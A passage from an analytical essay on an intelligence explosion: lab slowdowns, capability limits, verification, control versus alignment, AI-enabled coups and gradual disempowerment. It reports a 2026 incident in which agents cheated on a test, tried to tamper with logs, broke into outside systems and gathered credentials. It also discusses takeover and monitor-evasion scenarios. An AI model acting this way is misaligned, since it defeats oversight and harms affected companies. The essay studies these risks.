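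A general solution to weak supervision would help, because people could then train an AI system to judge better than they do. Wen and colleagues hope it would allow research on problems without a clear score. However, they could measure success in their experiment only because they had the correct answers and had hidden them from the agents, and there is no answer key for questions about which aims are worth pursuing.

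People also disagree about who is wise. If a company hired economists to rate its model's advice, the model might learn to recommend growth, whereas monks might teach it to recommend wanting less. Averaging the two sets of ratings could produce advice that neither group respects, and choosing one group would let the company decide which aims the model promotes. An AI system that explained how each group reasons would avoid both problems and might be very useful, but people would still have to decide which aims to pursue.

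People may also trust AI advice too much. Raters who reward advice for sounding wise may train a system to use a calm tone and balanced phrasing rather than to give wise advice. A genuine track record can also mislead. If an AI system had forecast a hundred elections well, a government might start to follow its views on what the country should want, although accurate forecasts are no evidence that those views are good. Leong expects AI to become superhuman at persuasion soon, which would make such mistakes more likely.

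It seems sensible to trust an AI adviser only on the kinds of question where somebody has checked its answers. Under that rule, AI could still speed up foresight a lot, but people would still make the judgments about aims, and new models do not make people think faster.

### Companies that want to slow down and keep up

According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, Pachocki expects AI to help with safety work such as alignment and monitoring, but probably not to speed it up as much as it could speed up pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

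Many of his colleagues want the option of slowing down. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that progress may soon have to slow, and that no company can risk slowing down alone. The government had already twice restricted or delayed access to leading models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

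In *An Alien Mind*, which followed on 6 September, Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He worries most that a model may not carry the values it learned in training into unfamiliar situations. OpenAI has checked for this mainly by reading the reasoning that models write down, but he reports that this is getting less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing anything down. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

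In the same essay he says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also says that greatly accelerating the field may not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively. He can sincerely hold both views, because a lab may need to accelerate to keep up even if it would be better for the whole field not to.

Two weeks later, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in November that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions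 without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He considers six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

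Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, and it wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. This rule would set a minimum time between generations. Growth could still be very fast, as with the three-month chip generations, and companies would have a reason to make each step as large as possible. A waiting period therefore works better with a limit on the size of each step.

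### Where to set a limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed such limits on the day Anthropic announced its delay. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

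Their preferred measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models are now below 0.8, the range in which strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared.

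Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, and according to the Free Press Journal, he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a limit, but it also makes it hard to decide where. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out that his proposal also didn't specify which safety milestone companies would have to reach, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman have since said that the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor a model.

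Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and then used them to argue against the proposal, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The table lists the logarithm of perplexity beside each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
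|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, yet a perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, because perplexity reflects pretraining and much of o3's ability came from the reinforcement learning that followed. Kaplan warns that a limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach an agent to chase points. Zvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare.

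Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before companies use a new model to develop its successor. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to write into an agreement. Companies could argue over every test, whereas rivals can at least see which of two numbers is lower.

A treaty based on computing power, another common suggestion, would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026 if it applied only above 10^26 training operations. Kaplan disclosed that they took fewer than that to train.

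### Rivals, verification and the power to halt

Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under the demanding conditions it set out, several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

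Verification is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its chips have many other uses, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems before, for example under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that the inspections and the trust behind them took decades to develop.

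Even a delay that a company announces itself can be impossible to confirm. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough safety work. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one to investors in a filing where false statements carry legal risk. Outside assessors working inside the company could check the dates. They would have more trouble checking the 14-day rule, because it exempts safety research. A better way to train a strong model from weak supervision could count as safety research and still make the model more capable.

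One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in front. Tomasik raised a similar concern in 2013, that if only thoughtful people slowed down, they would be less likely to win the race. But Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence induces others to race. A short delay seems a reasonable bet if a company's lead is big enough to cover it, but a long one needs its rivals to join.

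Slowing AI down would also postpone its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, so with a delay, some people would die waiting for treatments they could otherwise have had. A pause of several months would probably do less harm than it first appears, because people could keep using existing models and many discoveries are already held up waiting for trials or repairs.

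Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to protect themselves from other AI. This would be decisive if a rival were about to use something that current models couldn't stop. But in software security, AI has already found thousands of flaws that maintainers haven't fixed yet. Spending a few months fixing them might improve defence more than training a model that finds thousands more.

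A government able to halt AI research could abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let the government slow every company except a favoured one. Published criteria that apply equally to everyone, with a right of appeal to a court, would reduce this danger. These safeguards would also make the mechanism slower, which matters if a company could complete another round of improvement before the court rules.

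Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, expect progress in an intelligence explosion to outrun normal lawmaking. They want companies to report better, and governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion before one begins. Governments could, for example, cap how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or gain the ability to stop particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting down the whole building. The group also wants to help society adapt, through emergency plans, better medical defences, and AI tools that let citizens detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

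### What a pause would have to be used for

Suppose society needs three years at each level, so it adds a one-year pause to the level that lasts two years. The next level lasts one year and needs a two-year pause, and the one after that lasts six months and needs a pause of two and a half years. Pauses that only provide time would have to keep getting longer, until each lasted nearly three years. If companies kept building data centres during the pauses, progress might also be faster each time it resumed.

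A pause closes the gap for longer if people use it to shorten the learning time at later levels. Monitoring methods that still work on more capable models would do this, as would an inspection system that rival countries trust or spare vaccine factories. OpenAI's September pause did this on a small scale, because the new containment stayed in place after training resumed. It would also make sense to end a pause when somebody has demonstrated the improvement, rather than on a preset date. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach by saying it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

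Almost everything the companies propose to do with the time concerns control. A company could monitor a model perfectly and still have no good answer to what the model should be for. Altman and Brockman write that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't propose a way to do it. That would take something like legislative hearings, elections and negotiations between states. As Anthropic remarks, more intelligence can't make an election happen before the date set by a constitution. Six weeks may be long enough to secure a model against theft, but few parliaments could pass a law in that time, let alone agree on one with a rival country.

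## Would people be masters of the process or its raw material?

A government that can halt AI research has some power over an intelligence explosion. But to be masters of the process, people would also have to set its aims and understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong and correct it.

People can have some of these abilities without the others. A patient decides to have an operation and can cancel it until the anaesthetic takes effect, but after that cannot follow what the surgeon does or stop it. Patients accept this because surgeons train for years under supervision and answer to hospitals and courts. People might one day depend on very capable AI in a similar way, without comparable reasons to trust it.

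"Raw material" also has more than one meaning. An AI system might treat people as matter, taking the land, energy and even atoms they need to live. It might use their labour and data, much as companies already train models on what people have written. Or somebody might treat human minds as material by changing what people want. A healthy, well-fed population that wanted what its rulers had chosen for it would be raw material only in this last sense.

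An intelligence explosion could leave people in charge. It could also produce a system that harms people in pursuing its own goals, put a few people in control of everyone else, or gradually take away people's influence without anyone seizing power.

### Good's docile machine

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote the claim often leave out this condition.

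This condition is odd because people would be taking advice on control from a machine they can't yet control. A docile machine would probably give honest advice, but people need the advice most when the machine isn't docile, and then they have no reason to trust it. They could still use the advice if they checked it, which can be easier than producing it. For example, a machine might propose a new method of monitoring AI systems, and people could test the method on weaker models in which they had deliberately planted faults. The test would help only if the weaker models resembled the machine in the ways that matter.

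Six years earlier, Good (1959) had put the condition differently in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". A docile machine would carry out an order that would harm people, but a machine that served their interests might refuse to obey. People could therefore live very well under such a machine without being its masters.

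Good later lost his optimism. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a biographical note from 1998, which his assistant showed to Barrat, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He seems to have changed his mind about people's willingness to stop, but he gave no new argument in the note about whether a machine could be docile.

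Narayanan and Kapoor make the best modern case for people staying in charge. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies. Organisations already control workers they can't fully trust. A bank, for example, limits what each cashier can do and counts the money at the end of the day, so it doesn't have to rely on every cashier being honest.

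The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control would be enough without alignment. A bank's checks on its cashier would be much less reassuring if the cashier understood accounting far better than any auditor and had also designed the tills. AI companies are moving towards that arrangement, since their models write much of the code the companies run internally. Control may well be enough for systems near human ability, and it could give researchers time to work on alignment, but it is a weak plan for an explosion that produces systems far more capable than the people who check them.

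### Yudkowsky's argument about atoms

In his best-known argument, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. He says in a summary, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced and answered, that such a system wouldn't hate people, but it could make paperclips out of their atoms, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

One of the argument's two main premises is that intelligence does not fix aims, so a system could be brilliant at achieving almost any goal, including a pointless one. People may find this hard to believe because the intelligent beings they know are all human. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem like opposites, but their brains were nearly identical, and an artificial mind could differ from both of them much more than they differ from each other.

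The other premise is that most aims require resources. A system trying to prove theorems and one trying to make paperclips could both use another power station, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. If a system had an open-ended aim, gave no weight to people, and was strong enough to overcome their resistance, it would take the resources they live on. FOOM matters to the argument because it would make a system that strong.

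Yudkowsky argues that a system could know what is right without wanting to do it. This is a reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. Caplan, who is sceptical of Yudkowsky's warnings, agrees that AI systems are not "automatically nice". They seem to be correct, since someone might understand ethics well and still commit fraud.

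A better objection is that the premise about aims concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build a brilliant paperclip maximiser. Companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the models' aims are hardly a random draw from all possible aims. The danger is that training produces an aim that is close to the intended one but diverges from it in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki raises this danger when he worries about whether trained values carry over. How often it would happen is an empirical question that the premise doesn't settle.

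The premise about resources has exceptions too. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a system might find more resources or greater freedom of action useful, but they deny that every capable AI must seek power. Whether a system does so depends on its goal and constraints. A system with one minute to translate a letter gains nothing from acquiring a power station. But companies increasingly want agents that work on broad aims for days, and the premise is more plausible for those agents.

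Sparing people might also mean giving up very little. All human bodies together weigh roughly 400 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so they would be a poor source of atoms. Land and sunlight matter more, but the whole Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A system able to use the rest could leave people their share with almost no loss.

This helps if the system cares about people even slightly, but if it gives them no weight, losing even a tiny amount of resources is a reason not to spare them. The system would begin on Earth, where it would compete with people for land and electricity long before it could use the rest of the Sun's output. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival, so it could have a reason to disempower them even if it never needed their atoms.

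Disempowering people is easier than killing all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and conditions, and some might adapt even after a worldwide disaster. They distinguish extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of influence, in which people may live on comfortably. The argument about atoms best supports the loss of influence. It leads to extinction only if the system goes on to use nearly everything or treats the survivors as a threat.

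### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, though nobody had told them to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters, again without being told to.

According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents were trying to pass their test and discovered within four hours how to cheat on it. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Many believed the program would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before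 the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them the aim of gaining power. They kept pursuing an ordinary aim when they should have given up. This is some evidence that having an aim leads agents to seek resources.

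The evidence about the agents' values is mixed. Some saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused to join. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused, but it continued after a different agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

A University of Sydney article calls the incident a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI, not a sign of an emerging superintelligence. It objects to talk of agents "going rogue" because this blames the technology. Much of what OpenAI found supports this reading. The company had not applied the protections it uses for its public products, and in later tests the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with them in place. Its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in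 if it had been running.

The models' behaviour still matters when security is poor, just as it matters whether cashiers steal when a bank leaves its vault open. Organisations other than OpenAI have also reported trouble in such tests. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic investigation of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

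None of this shows that a far stronger system would try to take over. OpenAI's agents got in one another's way, and their activity had earlier knocked out the service they used to communicate. They were pursuing a test score and showed no sign of a lasting plan. A stronger system might better understand what its developers intended and stop, or it might pursue the wrong aim more quietly. The incident is compatible with both. The agents also tried to alter records of their own behaviour, so later incidents may leave less evidence.

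The incident suggests that mastery requires knowing what AI agents are doing as well as being able to stop them. OpenAI could have shut the agents down on any day, but it didn't know what they were doing. A team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July didn't grasp the significance of these signs. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

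### Rule by a few

A perfectly docile machine would remove the danger Yudkowsky describes, but it would obey whoever gave the orders. Chan and colleagues warn that courts, parliaments and rival states can check power only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to win over key officials.

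Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.004%. If AI systems replace all but ten, that chance rises to about 90%. Real people influence one another, and some coups survive a few refusals, but a plot that needs fewer people is still harder to stop.

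Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe how a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government then buys and deploys. A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks until it was ready to act. Hidden loyalties seem the most worrying, because the systems would pass their safety tests and look aligned to everyone else.

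The defences include searching models for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several suppliers. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law and giving each branch of government AI tools to check the others. They also note that power may stay divided if capability spreads quickly. Who commands a machine matters more the more completely it obeys. An AI soldier that refuses illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, but it would also be less docile than Good wanted.

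C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that humanity's growing power over nature leads to rule by a few. He thought some people always hold this power and use it over others, with nature as their instrument. The owners of aeroplanes, for example, can refuse to sell other people seats, or can bomb them. Each generation also has power over later ones. If one generation learned to shape the character of its descendants at will, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even if they had wonderful machines. A few hundred people within that generation, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would do the shaping.

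Lewis then argues that the Conditioners would have only their impulses to guide them. Older teachers believed they were bound by the values they passed on, but the Conditioners regard values as something they manufacture. Duty can't guide their choices, because they are also choosing what sense of duty to produce. They are left with impulses that come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis concludes that "if man chooses to treat himself as raw material, raw material he will be", and that when humanity completes its conquest of nature, the natural impulses of a few people will rule everyone else.

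The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Lewis in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks some people alive today could end up in the Conditioners' position, because aligning AI means choosing values for new minds. Even if the whole world voted on those values, the voters would be few compared with everyone who later lived with the result.

But Carlsmith denies that shaping future values has to be tyranny. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who cares only about paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and chooses Bob. This is very different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and rewiring her brain. Carlsmith also thinks Bob is free even if his creator correctly predicted everything he would do, because Bob acts for his own reasons and everyone's character has causes. Nor does Carlsmith think the Conditioners would have only impulses to guide them.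 People who love joy and could make themselves stop loving it can refuse because they see what would be lost, without needing a standard outside all their values.

These replies seem to answer the claim that all shaping of values is tyranny, but much of the danger remains. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. None of the copies would complain, but that would not be evidence that he had acted well. For people who already exist, Carlsmith gives weight to whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to, and can leave. He would welcome a thought experiment meant to change his moral views, but not a direct adjustment of his brain.

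An AI adviser that talks with a billion people every day falls somewhere between the two. It may use only words, but its owner could learn which words persuade which people. By Carlsmith's criteria, users would at least need to know what the owner was trying to make them believe and have access to other advisers.

### Losing influence by degrees

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Being needed gives people influence beyond what they get from voting and choosing what to buy, but that influence fades if AI systems do the work. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy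 or content.

The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers might use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and those laws could make it easier to replace more workers. Companies might also record people's work and use it as raw material to train the systems that will do that work next.

Suppose an office that decides who receives disability benefits gives the simple claims to an AI system. The system makes fewer mistakes than the staff, so the office gives it harder claims. Supervisors stop checking its decisions because they rarely find an error. The people who knew how to judge a claim retire, and nobody trains replacements. Claimants get faster and fairer decisions at every step. If the office hands over a tenth of its remaining decisions each year, people make about 35% of all decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty.

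Barrat quotes a 1962 chapter in which I. J. Good wrote that intelligent machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for problems their own existence had created, such as unemployment. Each round of advice could change society in ways that require more advice.

But people can hand over work without losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. On their definition, disempowerment is permanent only when people have no realistic way back. The benefits office could test how close it is to that point by running without AI for one week a year. If the week went badly, it would know it had to train staff again.

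This is the strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but it depends on somebody paying for the exercise. An office that kept spare staff would cost more than one that didn't, and that difference could be enough to end the practice among competing companies or armies. People could therefore see gradual disempowerment happening and still find that each organisation had a good reason to continue.

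### Between all and nothing

Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous even if people succeeded in aligning AI. It rejects the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect superintelligent AI, that people will lose power permanently if they fail to align it and that AI will solve their other problems if they succeed. Aligned AI could still help a small group take over. New weapons might also arrive before any system wise enough to help manage them, and some solutions work only if people adopt them before an explosion.

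An agreement to share power is one of those solutions. Suppose three countries are equally likely to come out ahead. An agreement would replace each country's one-in-three chance of gaining everything with a guaranteed third. The average share is the same, but most governments would presumably prefer the guaranteed third, since it would already make their country enormously rich and spare it the risk of domination. Once one country has won, sharing would require it to give away two-thirds for little in return.

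The winner might also break an earlier agreement, so the other countries need a way to enforce it. Forethought proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Each country would then have something to withhold if the winner broke the agreement. The drawback is that if more parties have powerful AI, more could misuse it and more would have to agree to any slowdown.

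Control can also be partial. People might set the broad aims, leave most of the methods to AI, and keep a veto over irreversible steps. They might have a firm say over AI in schools and hospitals but very little over AI in armies. A patient in surgery is neither the surgeon's master nor raw material, and many people would accept that position if they had good reason for trust and could choose again after waking up.

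Complete mastery of the process might not be desirable. Carlsmith observes that developers keep adjusting an existing AI system rather than creating one with finished values in a single step. This may be closer to rewiring an existing person than to creating a new one. If such systems have interests that matter morally, people could be treating those systems' minds as raw material. He thinks it permissible to change a mind's values when nothing else will stop a murder, but sees much less justification for doing it to a peaceful mind that merely wants different things. Forethought also wants early work on the rights of digital beings. These concerns don't justify handing over control before anyone can tell what a system wants.

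So the choice between master and raw material is mostly a false one, though the "all or nothing" view describes two important outcomes well. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, and under a dictatorship that could shape its subjects' minds, there might be no one who wanted to correct it.

### How speed changes the odds

A faster explosion reduces the chance that people stay in charge, mainly because they would understand less of what was happening. OpenAI's staff first noticed signs of a problem in late May, about eight weeks before the alarm on 19 July. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, those eight weeks would bring about as much progress as a year and a half does today. By the time anyone understood the problem, the company might have replaced the faulty model several times with successors that the model had helped to build.

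A faster pace does less to weaken people's ability to stop the process, because they can prepare for that in advance. Since the incident, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If progress were ten times faster, those 30 minutes would contain only five hours of progress at today's pace. Staff can follow this rule before they understand the problem, but it depends on the alarm going off, and the system may be good at avoiding that.

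A faster explosion makes a misaligned system more likely to prevail, since developers would have less time to test each generation and the newest system would be further ahead of anything that could resist it. It also makes rule by a few people more likely, because a lead of several months could become decisive before rivals caught up. Chan and colleagues add that rivals who foresaw this might threaten or attack the leader first. A very fast explosion could therefore cause a war even if nobody ended up ruling the world.

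Gradual disempowerment is mainly a risk of slow takeoffs, because institutions need time to hand over their work. An explosion lasting six weeks would probably bring a sudden crisis first. A takeoff lasting twenty years gives people time to become dependent on AI, so slowing AI down doesn't protect them from every bad outcome, though it does give them elections, court cases and some failures to learn from. Even these may come too late. If competition forced a benefits office to hand AI a tenth of its staff's remaining decisions every month, after a year the staff would make only 28% as many decisions as before, and the next election might still be three years away.

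A slower course therefore seems better overall, even though it makes one kind of failure more likely. In a fast one, people would have to rely mostly on arrangements they had already made. A parliament could not work out in an afternoon which orders its army's AI should refuse, but it could decide that years in advance.
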